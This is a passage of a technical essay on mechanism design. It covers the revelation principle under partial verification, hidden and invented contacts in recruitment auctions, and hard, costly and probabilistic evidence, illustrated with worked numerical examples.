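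Restrictions that allow lies in only one direction tend to satisfy the condition. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, give the example of a machine that can understate its speed but not overstate it. This satisfies the condition because an understatement of an understatement is still an understatement. They contrast such cases with restrictions that require a report to be close to the truth, which often violate the condition because two small lies can add up to one that is too large to be allowed.

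The reduction could fail in the same way if there were limits on hiding contacts. Suppose the seller would notice if someone hid two friends but not if they hid one. She wants to offer a private viewing to people who have at most one friend, and everyone would like a viewing. She can do this by offering it only to people who bring nobody. People with one friend will hide that friend to get in, but people with two can't hide both. If she instead offers it to everyone who reports at most one friend, people with two friends will hide one of them to get in. This is Green and Laffont's example again, where type 1 has two friends, type 2 has one and type 3 has none.

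Without the principle, even deciding whether a rule is implementable can be very difficult. A designer who can rely on truthful mechanisms only has to compare each type's honest payoff with its payoff from each lie it can tell. Auletta and colleagues prove that without this shortcut the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. They show this for one agent, two outcomes and at most three possible lies per type, and Caragiannis and colleagues show that it remains true with at most two. With at most one lie per type, a fast method exists. Simple preferences don't remove the difficulty. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that finding the designer's best mechanism is NP-hard even with two outcomes and identical preferences for all types.

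### Contacts satisfy the condition

Kawasaki, Barrot and colleagues apply this theory to recruitment in an appendix to *Strategy-Proof and Non-Wasteful Multi-Unit Auction via Social Network* (2019). Their auction sells several identical items, and each buyer wants one. They consider only direct mechanisms and give two reasons why this involves no loss of generality.

Kawasaki and his co-authors require a direct mechanism to allocate items only to people connected to the seller by a chain of invitations, to stop it from using knowledge that no real seller could have. This isn't quite enough, because a rule could still sell a painting to Ann at a price equal to the bid of Ben, who was never invited. *Optimal Diffusion Auctions* closes this gap with a stricter requirement that unconnected people's reports affect nobody.

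The other reason is that the reports available to buyers satisfy the nested range condition. A buyer with contacts $r_i$ can report any value and any $r'_i \subseteq r_i$. If $r''_i \subseteq r'_i$ and $r'_i \subseteq r_i$, then $r''_i \subseteq r_i$, so a buyer who can pass for someone with fewer contacts can also pass for anyone that person can pass for. Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that one can study outcomes in dominant strategies using only direct mechanisms. Li, Hao and Zhao had alluded to this argument without writing it out.

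The conclusion is right, but Green and Laffont's theorem doesn't fully establish it. The theorem covers only mechanisms that accept a single message, which has to be a type. A real seller can also ask questions, reveal bids, make offers and spread the invitations over several rounds.

Allowing messages beyond type reports can let a designer implement more rules. Strausz adds to the three-type example an outcome $x_3$ that every type finds exactly as good as $x_2$, and supposes that the designer wants type 2 to get $x_2$ and type 3 to get $x_3$. Both types have to report 3 to set themselves apart from type 1, so a mechanism that accepts only types as messages can't give them different outcomes. If the designer also lets them say "a" or "b", with no proof required, she can give $x_2$ for one and $x_3$ for the other. A proof for recruitment should therefore start from a general game rather than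 assume that agents report only their types.

### A proof for games with several stages

A multi-stage recruitment game begins with the people the seller can contact. At each stage, those who have heard about the sale may send the seller messages and invite some of their contacts. Participants may see part of what has happened, such as the current price, and the rules may specify which messages are allowed when. Everyone in the same position can send the same messages, whatever their type. A person's type restricts only whom she can invite. When the game ends, the rules set the allocation and payments based on everything that has happened. People who never heard about the sale get nothing and pay nothing.

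A plan for type $t_i = (v_i, r_i)$ specifies what agent i does at every point, given what she has seen. Suppose every type has a dominant plan, written $\sigma_i(t_i)$. The direct mechanism then works as follows:

1. Each person who hears about the sale reports a value and invites contacts. The seller records this as $t'_i = (v'_i, r'_i)$.
2. When no more reports are coming in, the seller plays the original game on paper, using the plan $\sigma_i(t'_i)$ for each person who reported.
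3. She carries out the result. Anyone who reported but never entered the game on paper gets nothing, pays nothing and has no effect on the others.

The seller always has the reports she needs, assuming for now that everyone who hears about the sale responds. The game on paper starts with her own contacts, who have all reported. The plan $\sigma_i(t'_i)$ invites only people in $r'_i$, and agent i really invited those people in step 1, so they have reported too. The same is true of the people they invite on paper, and so on until the game ends.

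If everyone is truthful, the seller uses the plans the agents would have used in the original game, so the outcome is the same.

Now suppose that agent i's type is $t_i$ but she reports $t'_i$, with $r'_i \subseteq r_i$. The seller will use the plan $\sigma_i(t'_i)$ for her. In the original game, agent i could have followed that plan herself. Its messages are open to everyone, and its invitations go only to people in $r'_i$, all of whom she knows. Let $U_i$ be her payoff in the original game. Because $\sigma_i(t_i)$ is dominant,

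$$U_i(\sigma_i(t_i), \sigma_{-i}(t'_{-i});\, t_i) \ \ge\ U_i(\sigma_i(t'_i), \sigma_{-i}(t'_{-i});\, t_i)$$

for every combination $t'_{-i}$ of the others' reports. The left-hand side is what she gets in the direct mechanism by telling the truth, and the right-hand side is what she gets by lying. If her lie cuts somebody off, $t'_{-i}$ still includes the report that this person would have made, but the game on paper never reaches them, so the report has no effect.

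For example, suppose the seller knows only Ann and offers her the painting for 3. If Ann declines, she can introduce a friend. The seller then pays her 2, whether or not the friend buys, and offers the friend the painting for 6. If the painting is worth $v$ to Ann, she gains $v - 3$ by buying, 2 by declining and introducing a friend, or nothing by just declining. If she has a friend to introduce, her dominant plan is to buy if $v$ is at least 5 and otherwise to introduce the friend. If she has none, she should buy if $v$ is at least 3.

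Ann values the painting at 4 and knows Ben, who values it at 10. In the direct mechanism, her possible reports include these:

| Ann's report | The game on paper | Ann's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Value 4, invites Ben (the truth) | Ann declines and introduces Ben, who buys for 6 | 2 |
| Value 4, invites nobody | Ann buys for 3 | 1 |
| Value 9, invites Ben | Ann buys for 3, and Ben never enters | 1 |
| Value 2, invites nobody | Ann declines, and there is no sale | 0 |

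Ann could have produced each of these results in the original game, and she would have chosen the first.

The third row shows why the seller sometimes has to ignore people. Suppose Ann really values the painting at 9. In the original game, she buys it at once, and the seller never meets Ben. In the direct mechanism, Ann invites Ben, and he reports a value of 10. The seller would rather sell to him for 6 than to Ann for 3. But if the seller did that, Ann would have been better off hiding Ben.

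So the direct mechanism can require invitations that the original game did not. This makes no difference to Ann if invitations take no effort and she can send as many as she likes. If they take effort, or if she can send only a few, honesty may have a disadvantage for her that the proof leaves out.

The proof also holds fixed what each person would report if invited. Suppose Carl knows Ben too, and Ben bids higher if he hears about the sale from Ann than from Carl. Ann's decision to invite Ben would then change his bid. The static model excludes this because people report without seeing anyone else's moves.

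Under these assumptions, the impossibility result for recruitment auctions also applies to any sequence of offers, questions and introduction fees that gives everyone a dominant plan. When Ann and Ben haggle over a resale, usually neither has a dominant plan, so that case needs a Bayesian version of the proof.

### Truthful mechanisms in which inviting never pays

Incentive compatibility allows Ann to be indifferent about inviting Ben, as she was under the information diffusion mechanism. It even allows a second-price auction among only the seller's own contacts, in which recruits have no role. This auction has dominant strategies, so the proof applies to it, and in the direct version Ann invites Ben and the seller ignores him.

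Kawasaki and colleagues compare their auction with two simple mechanisms of this kind. One runs VCG among the seller's contacts only, and the other gives the items away to the people closest to the seller. In both, bidding truthfully and inviting everyone is a dominant strategy, but so is bidding truthfully and inviting nobody.

Their own mechanism considers participants in order of their distance from the seller. When $q$ items remain, it offers the next person one at a price equal to the $q$-th highest bid among the others, excluding earlier winners and anyone who depends on that person for an invitation. If there are fewer than $q$ such bids, the price is zero. The mechanism never loses money and never leaves an item unsold while somebody connected to the seller is without one.

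When there are two or more items, hiding contacts is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose the seller has two items and knows Ann and Carl. Ann's value is now 15, and she knows Ben, whose value is 20. Carl's value is 9, and he knows Dora, whose value is 10. Carl and Ann are equally close to the seller, and Carl goes first.

- If Ann invites Ben, Carl's price is the second-highest of Ann's and Ben's bids, which is 15, so he gets nothing. Ann's price is the second-highest of Carl's and Dora's bids. She buys for 9.
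- If Ann hides Ben, only her own bid counts towards Carl's price. The price is therefore zero, and Carl takes an item. With one item left, Ann has to pay Dora's bid of 10.

Hiding Ben costs Ann 1. (The paper has the values corresponding to Carl's and Dora's the other way round, which would make Ann pay 9 in both cases. Swapping them gives the prices the paper states.) If everyone is truthful, Ben buys the second item for 10 and the seller earns 19. Under either of the simple mechanisms, Ann and Carl would each get an item for free.

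The definition of incentive compatibility covers mechanisms in which buyers never gain by inviting others. This makes an impossibility result stronger, because it rules out those mechanisms too. But a seller who wants recruits can't rely on incentive compatibility alone. She could add a small payment for each invitation. The mechanism would stay truthful, because a buyer who hides contacts loses some of the payment and gains nothing in return. The seller would have to pay for every invitation, including those to people who make no difference to the sale.

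### Is the condition also necessary when there are payments?

Kawasaki and colleagues describe the nested range condition as both necessary and sufficient when the designer can use payments, as in an auction. Whether that is correct depends on whether the truthful mechanism must keep the original payments.

In Green and Laffont's example, suppose the payoffs are in money and the designer pays 5 to anyone who reports type 1. Type 1 now gets $10 + 5 = 15$ by telling the truth, the same as he would get by claiming to be type 2. Nobody else can claim to be type 1, so the payment does not induce any false reports. A truthful mechanism can therefore implement the rule even though the nested range condition fails. Caragiannis and colleagues give a similar example.

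The same method works for any rule with these reportable sets. The designer first pays type 2 enough to stop him claiming to be type 3, then pays type 1 enough to stop him claiming to be type 2. Auletta and colleagues note that payments can make every rule implementable whenever no chain of false claims leads back to the type it started from, a result they credit to Singh and Wittman's *Implementation with partial verification* (2001). Truthful mechanisms can then implement every rule, so the condition isn't necessary.

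The truthful version may cost more, though. In the example, the original mechanism paid nothing, while the truthful one pays 5 to type 1. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) distinguishes between designers who can change the payments and designers who have to keep them. The nested range condition is necessary for those who have to keep them. The statement by Kawasaki and his co-authors is therefore correct for a designer who wants to reproduce both the allocation and the payments, but not for one who cares only about the allocation.

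Payments don't always restore the reduction. Suppose a council wants to give a flat to type A, who would pay 1 for it, and not to type B, who would pay 3, because A is poorer. Each can claim to be the other. Let $P$ be the extra money a person gets for going without the flat. A will report truthfully only if $P \le 1$, and B only if $P \ge 3$, so no truthful mechanism works. Now add a type C that B can claim to be but A can't, and that shouldn't get the flat either. The council can pay 4 to anyone who claims to be C and give the flat to anyone who reports A or B. B will claim to be C and take the money, and A will get the flat.

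A and B can each claim to be the other, so any payment that makes one report more attractive also tempts the other type. Yu (2011), in *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle*, gives the correct condition for the case in which payments can change. In Kephart's presentation, types belong to the same group if they can reach one another through chains of claims, and the principle holds exactly when all the types in each group can make the same claims. In the council's problem, A and B form a group, but only B can claim to be C, so the condition fails.

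Yu was correcting an earlier attempt by Auletta and his co-authors, who had applied the nested range condition (NRC) to a reduced version of the graph showing who can claim to be whom. In *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"* (2011), Auletta, Penna and colleagues concede the error and add that when payments are allowed, "not even NRC guarantees that the Revelation Principle holds".

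That isn't true of the full condition, because the proof of sufficiency above already allows for payments. If it were, the argument for contacts would fail. The full condition also implies Yu's. If a chain of claims leads from A to B, the nested range condition lets A claim to be B directly, and therefore make every claim B can make. If another chain leads from B back to A, B can also make every claim A can make, so both types can make the same claims. The remark therefore makes sense only for the reduced graph.

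When agents can hide contacts, each of Yu's groups consists of all the types with the same contacts. Types in a group may have different values, but they can all report any value and hide any of the same people. Singh and Wittman show that restrictions on lying may make efficient trade between a buyer and a seller possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. The limits on what Ann and Ben can say about their contacts don't help them in this way, because they can still claim any value.

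The reduction for recruitment uses the nested range condition only to guarantee that truthful mechanisms are enough. The condition isn't necessary when payments can change, so the revelation principle also holds in some settings where the condition fails. This doesn't affect the guarantee for contacts.

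## When must the designer ask before anyone is invited?

In the static mechanism, Ann sends all her invitations at the start, before the seller has heard from anyone. This works if she can invite everyone she knows and invitations take no time or money. If she can send only one, the right person to invite may depend on what another participant tells the seller, so the seller has to ask that participant before Ann invites anyone. Asking first also helps when invitations take time or money, because the seller can then request only the necessary ones.

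### Invitations as hard evidence

*Hard evidence* is something that a person can show only if a certain fact is true. In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, Bull and Watson (2002) give the example of someone on an archaeological expedition who may have found a rare coin. If he found it, he can show it to a court or hide it; otherwise, he has nothing to show. Only he can decide whether to show the coin, so Bull and Watson call showing it an *inalienable action*.

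Invitations work the same way as long as nobody can invent contacts. If Ben turns up because Ann told him about the sale, his arrival proves that she knows him, but if nobody turns up, the seller can't tell whether Ann knows nobody or kept quiet. The seller can't invite Ben herself because she has never heard of him.

Bull and Watson treat evidence separately from messages. The designer can invent as many messages as she likes, and anyone can send them, but she can't invent evidence. The usual simulation still works for messages, so if a static mechanism implements a rule, so does one in which everyone truthfully reports a type and shows some evidence. But this doesn't determine which evidence each type should show.

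She can settle that in advance if the evidence satisfies *normality*, meaning that each type has one piece or bundle of evidence that proves as much as all its evidence together. Write $E(t)$ for the things that type $t$ is able to show, of which she must choose one, counting a bundle as a single choice. Normality requires every type $t$ to have some $e$ in $E(t)$ such that, for every type $t'$,

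$$e \in E(t') \ \Rightarrow\ E(t) \subseteq E(t')$$

Bull and Watson call this $e$ the type's maximal evidence. When invitations are unlimited, Ann's maximal evidence is inviting everyone she knows. Anyone else who could invite the same people must know them all, and so could invite any smaller group of them.

Now suppose that each person can bring only one guest. If Ann knows both Ben and Dora, she can invite either, but somebody who knows only one of them can invite that one too. Neither invitation proves that Ann knows both, so normality fails.

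Whom Ann should invite then depends on the rule. If the seller wants to give a bonus to everyone who knows Ben, Ann should invite Ben, because otherwise people who know only Dora could collect the bonus by copying her. If the bonus is for everyone who knows Dora, Ann should invite Dora. Bull and Watson make this point with three types and two documents, and conclude that evidence has no fixed meaning without normality.

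### A colleague who has to speak first

With two players, the order of moves can also matter when normality fails. In Bull and Watson's example, both players know whether the state is X, Y or Z, but the designer doesn't. She wants player 2 to pay player 1 one unit in states X and Z and nothing in state Y, and these are the only possible outcomes. Player 1 has no evidence. Player 2 must show one document. Player 2 has only Q in state X and only R in state Z, but can choose either in state Y.

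No static mechanism works. Suppose both players report the state while player 2 shows her document, and she shows Q in state Y. The designer must decide what happens if player 1 reports X but player 2 reports Y and shows Q.

- The state may be Y, with player 1 lying to get paid. To deter him, the designer must order no payment.
- The state may be X, with player 2 lying to avoid paying. To deter her, the designer must order the payment.

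The designer sees the same reports and the same document in both cases. If player 2 shows R in state Y instead, the same conflict arises when player 1 reports Z.

A sequential mechanism does work. Player 1 names the state, and player 2 then chooses her document. She has to pay unless player 1 named Y or her document proves him wrong. In state Y, she can refute a report of X by showing R and a report of Z by showing Q. No single document refutes both lies, so she needs to know which one he told before she chooses.

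Bull and Watson don't discuss recruitment, but their example translates easily. Suppose Ann knows Ben, Dora or both, and can invite one person or nobody. Her colleague Carl knows which of them she knows. The seller has a commission of 1 that must go to either Ann or Carl. She wants Ann to have it if Ann knows both people, and Carl to have it otherwise. She asks Carl first, tells Ann what he said, and then waits to see whom Ann invites:

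| Carl's report | Who gets the commission |
|---|---|
| Ann knows both | Ann |
| Ann knows only Ben | Ann if she invites Dora, otherwise Carl |
| Ann knows only Dora | Ann if she invites Ben, otherwise Carl |

If Ann knows both Ben and Dora, she can refute either lie, so Carl gets nothing no matter what he reports. If she knows only Ben, Carl gets the commission by telling the truth, because Ann can't invite Dora.

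In Bull and Watson's example player 2 has to show a document, whereas Ann can also invite nobody. The sequential mechanism still works with this extra option, because inviting nobody never refutes Carl. The static mechanism still fails, because whatever Ann does when she knows both people, she could also do when she knows only one of them. Suppose that she invites Ben or nobody when she knows both. To stop Carl from falsely reporting that she knows only Ben, the seller has to give Ann the commission when Carl makes that report and she acts this way. But then Ann will act the same way when she really does know only Ben, and take the commission from Carl. If she invites Dora instead, the same argument applies when she knows only Dora.

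The example depends on the seller having to pay either Ann or Carl. If she can keep the commission, she can ask them both at the same time and pay nobody when they disagree. Neither can then gain by lying alone, and the seller doesn't need any invitations as proof. Bull and Watson note that implementation becomes trivial in this way when there are at least two players and the designer can punish them with a bad enough outcome. But Ann and Carl might both say that Ann knows two people when she knows one. That is also an equilibrium, since Carl gets nothing whether he agrees or disagrees.

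### Report, instruction, evidence

Bull and Watson prove that, under normality, a static mechanism can implement anything a dynamic one can. Their proof resembles the one for hidden contacts, except that everyone also shows the maximal evidence of the type they report. If type A can show type B's maximal evidence, normality means A has all of B's evidence, so A could have followed B's plan in the original game.

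This result is for Bayesian equilibrium, whereas the proof for hidden contacts was for dominant strategies. It also assumes a fixed set of players, each of whom presents evidence exactly once, so it doesn't directly cover Ben, who joins only after Ann invites him.

Without normality, Bull and Watson show that three stages are enough:

1. Each player privately reports a type to the designer.
2. The designer sends each player a private message.
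3. All the players present their evidence at the same time.

The designer again simulates the original game. In the second stage, she tells each player what they would have known in the original game when it was time to show evidence. If everyone then shows what their reported types would have shown, she carries out the simulated outcome. If not, she finds the first player to depart from the plan and works out what would have happened if that player had shown the same evidence in the original game. Every lie therefore leads to a result the player could already have obtained in the original game.

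The messages are private because Ann's instruction may depend on Carl's report, and she might profit from lying if she knew more about his report than she would have in the original game. If all the players know the state, as in the example, the designer can skip the second stage and make the reports public. Bull and Watson compare the procedure to a trial, in which each side makes its claims and then produces evidence for them.

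In recruitment, the first stage can include only people the seller can already reach. Ben may know something that affects whom Carl should invite, but he can't report it until Ann has brought him in. If the network is several links deep, the seller may therefore need to ask new questions after each round of invitations.

Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, study agents who can send messages that partially prove their type. If agents can send any combination of the messages available to them, a version of the revelation principle holds. If some combinations are impossible, static mechanisms no longer suffice. In that case, if the designer has an outcome bad enough to punish each agent, the agents can report first and a mediator can then request particular proofs. If she has no such outcome, she may achieve more by having agents reveal their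 evidence gradually, which Deneckere and Severinov offer as a foundation for a theory of debate.

This seems to conflict with Bull and Watson's result that all the players can present their evidence together in the last stage, but Bull and Watson let each player present evidence only once, whereas Deneckere and Severinov allow several rounds. It therefore matters whether a limit on invitations applies per day or in total. If Ann can send one invitation a day and the sale stays open long enough, she can eventually invite everyone, and normality holds. If she can send only two in total, normality fails whenever she might know three people. The seller could then ask for one guest, see who comes, and use that information to choose the second request.

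### Making the invitation part of the outcome

A static direct mechanism is enough even here if the outcome includes the evidence that an agent must show, as Strausz proposes. In the commission example, Ann and Carl report at the same time. If Carl reports that Ann knows only Ben, and Ann reports that she knows both Ben and Dora, the outcome is that Ann gets the commission and must invite Dora, with a heavy penalty if she doesn't. Ann will claim to know both only if she does, so neither she nor Carl gains by lying about whom she knows.

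Everyone reports once, so the reporting is static. But Ann still invites Dora after Carl has spoken, and only because of what he said. Strausz's approach changes what counts as the outcome but not the order of events. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023), which replaced Strausz's paper, treats Bull and Watson's three-stage mechanism as a direct mechanism in Myerson's more general sense, in which people report truthfully and then follow a recommendation.

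Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz disagree with the earlier literature on one substantive point: whether a contract can oblige someone to show evidence. They call evidence *controllable* if a contract can do this. Bull and Watson assume that evidence isn't controllable, so the designer can only decide how to respond to whatever the agent chooses to show.

A two-type example from their paper shows why this matters. In recruitment terms, suppose Ann knows either Ben in Paris or Dora in Rome, and a gallery wants to post her to the city where her contact lives. Ann would prefer the other city. With binding contracts, the gallery can let her choose between "go to Paris and invite Ben" and "go to Rome and invite Dora", because she can fulfil only the one that names her contact.

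Without binding contracts, Ann can choose to invite nobody, and the gallery still has to send her somewhere. If it sends her to Paris, she will keep quiet when she knows Dora, and if it sends her to Rome, she will keep quiet when she knows Ben. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that, for mechanisms without randomness, the whole advantage of control comes from being able to rule out unwanted evidence, such as Ann's silence. An outcome that every type considers the worst, which could be a large fine, works equally well, because the designer can attach it to whatever she doesn't want to see.

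If people can invite freely, the seller may need neither control nor randomness. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show that, with a single agent, neither helps if the evidence is normal and every piece of evidence is maximal for some type. Contacts meet both conditions if, whenever someone might know a group of people, someone else might know only part of that group. Inviting some of one's contacts then looks the same as inviting all of a smaller set. In the gallery example, Ann always knows somebody, so inviting nobody isn't maximal for any type, and the second condition fails.

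### Asking for a random guest

When invitations are limited, the seller can sometimes learn more by choosing her request at random. Suppose again that Ann knows Ben, Dora or both, can invite only one person, and has no colleague to report on her. The seller wants to give Ann a reward that Ann values at 4 if she knows both people and 3 if she knows only one. The seller can also give Ann nothing.

If the seller always asks those who claim to know both Ben and Dora to bring Ben, anyone who knows Ben will make that claim. So the seller tosses a coin after hearing the claim and asks for Ben or Dora. Ann gets 4 if she brings the requested guest and nothing otherwise. If she knows both, she can always bring the right one. If she knows only one, she gets 3 by being honest and 2 on average by claiming to know both. These payoffs come from an example by Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz that uses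 evidence instead of guests.

The invitation has to come after both the claim and the coin toss. If Ann had to invite someone while making her claim, she would invite Ben if she knew only him, and she might also invite him if she knew both people.

The seller also needs to be able to threaten to give Ann nothing. If the least the seller could give were 3, people with one contact would lose nothing by claiming two. Let $p$ be the probability that the seller asks for Ben when someone claims both contacts. Someone who knows only Ben would get 4 with probability $p$ and 3 otherwise, so lying is unattractive only if $p = 0$. For someone who knows only Dora, the same reasoning requires $p = 1$, so no value of $p$ deters both lies.

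The penalty may have to be large if people claim many contacts. Suppose Ann lists $k$ people, one of whom she doesn't know, and the seller asks for one of them at random. The seller catches the lie with probability $1/k$. If Ann gains $G$ from an undetected lie and loses $F$ if caught, she has no reason to lie as long as

$$F \ \ge\ (k-1)\,G$$

With ten names and a gain of 2, the penalty must be at least 18. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz derive a bound that grows in the same way. They show that random requests are as powerful as letting the agent show all their evidence at once, provided there is a single agent, the evidence is controllable and penalties are high enough. The limit on invitations then does not restrict what the seller can implement.

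### Does individual rationality rule out the fines?

A designer who must leave every truthful participant at least as well off as if they had stayed out can still threaten fines, provided no truthful person ever pays one. The random request meets this condition. If Ann really knows both Ben and Dora, she can bring whichever one the seller names. Only people who made a false claim, or who refuse to keep a promise they could keep, pay the fine.

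Fines for silence are different because people who really know nobody would have to pay them too, as in a recruitment auction. In the gallery example, everybody knows someone, so the gallery can fine Ann for inviting nobody without harming an honest person. If some people knew nobody, the gallery would have to offer them a posting that requires no invitation. Ann could take it too, so the gallery's rule would fail even with binding contracts.

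Recruitment auctions also ensure that truthful bidders end up no worse off than if they had stayed out, whomever they invite. If the seller extends that protection to a buyer who claims two contacts and then brings nobody, the most the seller can do is exclude the buyer from the sale, so that the buyer loses whatever she would have gained from it.

This is enough in the coin-toss example because, if staying out is worth nothing, Ann gives up a sure 3 for an even chance of 4. It may not be enough with longer lists, since by the same calculation as before, honest participation has to be worth at least $(k-1)G$ to her, or 18 with ten names. The same limit applies if Ann can hear the request and then walk away without paying. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz interpret the penalty as one a court imposes for breach of contract, and for most of their analysis they assume that the agent has to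 take part.

### When invitations cost something

So far, the only obstacle has been a limit on the number of invitations. Costs cause a different problem, because an honest report may be more expensive than a dishonest one.

Kephart gives an example in which lying is costly. Pam wants to sell a crate of produce, which may be fresh, decent or rotten. Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten, but can judge it only by its appearance. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. She can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, and rotten produce look fresh for 30.

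If Beth accepts anything that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 on making rotten produce look decent, because a sale is worth 20 to her. Beth should accept only what looks fresh. Pam will then spend 10 on making decent produce look fresh, but she won't spend 30 on doing the same with rotten produce. Beth gets the result she wants, buying fresh and decent produce but not rotten, only because Pam misrepresents the decent crates. For Pam to leave decent produce undisguised, Beth would have to accept crates that look decent, and Pam would then make rotten produce look decent too.

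With invitations, telling the truth also takes effort. In the earlier example, the seller offers Ann the painting for 3 and, if she declines, pays her 2 for introducing a friend. Suppose that making an introduction now takes effort that reduces Ann's gain by 0.5. If she values the painting at 9, she buys it for a gain of 6 and never contacts Ben. In the static direct mechanism, she must invite Ben anyway to be honest, which reduces her gain to 5.5, so she does better by hiding him.

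The seller should ask Ann for her value and her contacts first, and request an invitation only if the original game would have led to one. This avoids paying her 0.5 to invite a guest who has no part in the sale. If Ann reports a value of 9, she buys the painting and the seller asks for nothing more. If she reports a value of 4, the seller asks her to introduce Ben, and she gains 1.5 by doing so, compared with 1 from buying.

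Ann can now claim to have a friend she doesn't have, since her claim comes without proof. But if the seller asks for the friend and nobody comes, the seller doesn't need to fine Ann. She can treat Ann as having declined the painting and introduced nobody, which Ann could have done in the original game.

Asking first saves more when the need for an invitation depends on other people. Suppose the seller wants Ben at the sale only if Carl bids low, and Carl is equally likely to bid high or low. In a static mechanism, Ann has to invite Ben before anyone knows Carl's bid, which costs 0.5 every time. If the seller hears Carl's bid first, the average cost falls to 0.25.

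Normality is less useful when evidence is costly. Kephart points out that even an agent who can show everything she has may find it so costly that she would rather not participate, or would pose as someone with nothing to show. A buyer with two hundred contacts may well do the same if the mechanism requires her to write to all of them. A kind of revelation principle still holds if agents report first and then provide only the evidence requested. Kephart calls it weak because it doesn't specify which evidence the designer should request from each type, and finding that out can be computationally hard.

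Bull (2008), in *Mechanism Design with Moderate Evidence Cost*, similarly concludes that designers who can use payments can restrict attention to a class of three-stage mechanisms. If there are at least two players and all of them know the state, a version of these mechanisms avoids the cost of evidence because nobody produces any in equilibrium.

In the commission example, Carl tells the truth because Ann could refute a lie, so Ann never has to invite anyone. The threat works as long as an invitation costs her less than the commission is worth. This clearly benefits a court, which reaches the right decision without making anyone pay for evidence. A seller may be less pleased, because she learns whom Ann knows but neither Ben nor Dora comes to the sale.

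### When invitations fail or contacts take some finding

Ben may ignore Ann's invitation. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study tests that each type passes with some probability. An agent can also fail on purpose, and the designer can't tell whether a failure was deliberate. "Bring Ben" is a test of this kind if the seller can't tell whether Ben ignored Ann's invitation or Ann never sent one.

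Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, with one agent, the designer only needs to ask for the agent's type, choose a test, possibly at random, and base the outcome on the report, the test and the result. She doesn't have to send any other message, because she can always let the agent try to pass. Where the original mechanism would have told the agent to fail, she treats a pass as a failure.

The tests work in only one direction because anyone can deliberately fail them. If people who know Ben can always bring him and others never can, the seller can reserve a prize for those who know him by requiring them to bring him. She can't use this test to reserve the prize for people who don't know him, because those who do would keep quiet about it to get the prize.

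Unreliable guests also affect which fines the designer can use. Suppose Ben and Dora each accept an invitation with probability 0.8. In the coin-toss example, someone who knows both then gets $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ on average. She still prefers this to claiming one contact and getting 3, but one time in five she gets nothing despite being honest. If guests accepted less than three quarters of the time, she would rather hide a contact, and the seller would have to soften the penalty for a missing guest. A penalty that leaves people worse off than if they had stayed out will sometimes fall on honest participants. Individual rationality then rules it out, unless the designer requires only that honest people do well enough on average.

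Ball and Kattwinkel's counterpart to normality concerns which test to use. Roughly, a test is more *discerning* for a given type than another if the designer can convert its results so that they give that type the same chance of passing as the other test would, and give no one else a better chance. Suppose people who know Ben can bring him with probability 0.8, and others never can. The seller might instead ask for a description of his collection, which people who know him can give with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.4. Bringing Ben is the more discerning test for people who know him, so she never needs the other one for people who claim to.

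Tests can't always be ranked this way. If everyone who knows Ben could describe his collection, and half of the others could too, neither test would be more discerning, because asking about the collection would sometimes let liars through while the other test would sometimes fail honest people. If each type does have a most discerning test, the designer can give it to anyone who claims to be that type, whatever rule she wants to implement.

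Ann may also not know in advance whom she will be able to find. She might have to look through old letters or ask around at a former workplace. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, study an agent who searches for evidence with uncertain results. Applied to Ann, their general procedure has seven stages:

1. Ann reports what she privately knows, including how she could search.
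2. The seller recommends a way of searching.
3. Ann searches and finds some people.
4. She reports whom she has found.
5. The seller tells her whom to invite.
6. Ann sends the invitation.
7. The seller decides on the outcome.

Ben-Porath and his co-authors note that each of these steps may be necessary in general. Ann reports a second time because the search gives her new private information, which she couldn't have included in her first report.

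Normality shortens the procedure, but it now has to apply to whom Ann found, not just to her original type. For each set of people she might find, she must be able to send an invitation, or a bundle of them, that proves she found them all. Suppose one type of agent finds either Ben alone or both Ben and Dora, while another type always finds Dora alone. If Ann can send only one invitation and she invites Ben, she proves that she is the first type, but not whether she also found Dora. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the difference between proving her type and proving whom she found can matter to the designer.

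If Ann can invite everyone she finds, normality holds and the fourth and fifth stages are unnecessary, because she invites them all. These stages can also be unnecessary when normality fails. Suppose one type always finds both Ben and Dora, and another finds Ben 30% of the time and Dora otherwise. With a limit of one invitation, normality fails, but the seller can always ask those who report finding both to bring Ben, because the other type is less likely to find Ben than to find Dora.

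The results hold whether or not searching is costly. Even in the shorter procedure, the seller has to hear from Ann before the search begins, because the best place for her to look may depend on something only she knows. If the seller is content with the people Ann can already reach and lets her invite them all for free, the seller doesn't need to hear from her first.

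## What if agents can invent contacts?

So far, we have assumed that Ann can hide Ben but can't invite someone who doesn't exist. That is reasonable if the seller meets every bidder in person. If the sale takes place online, Ann can open a second email account under the name Eve and invite Eve to the sale. Ann can then bid and send invitations as Eve. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and auction theorists call it false-name bidding.

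The revelation principle mostly survives invented people, but many truthful mechanisms stop being truthful.

### How Eve earns money for Ann

*Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) lets a buyer create any number of false identities. Each can make any bid and invite the buyer's real contacts and her other false identities. Nobody else knows these identities, so every chain of invitations from the seller to one of them passes through the buyer.

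In the original example, Ann values the painting at 4, Carl at 2 and Ben, whom only Ann can invite, at 10. The table shows what Ann gains in total, including anything Eve pays or receives:

| | VCG | Information diffusion mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ann invites Ben and invents nobody | 8 | 2 |
| Ann invites Ben and Eve, and Eve bids 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ann invites only Eve, who bids 0 and invites Ben | 14 | 2 |

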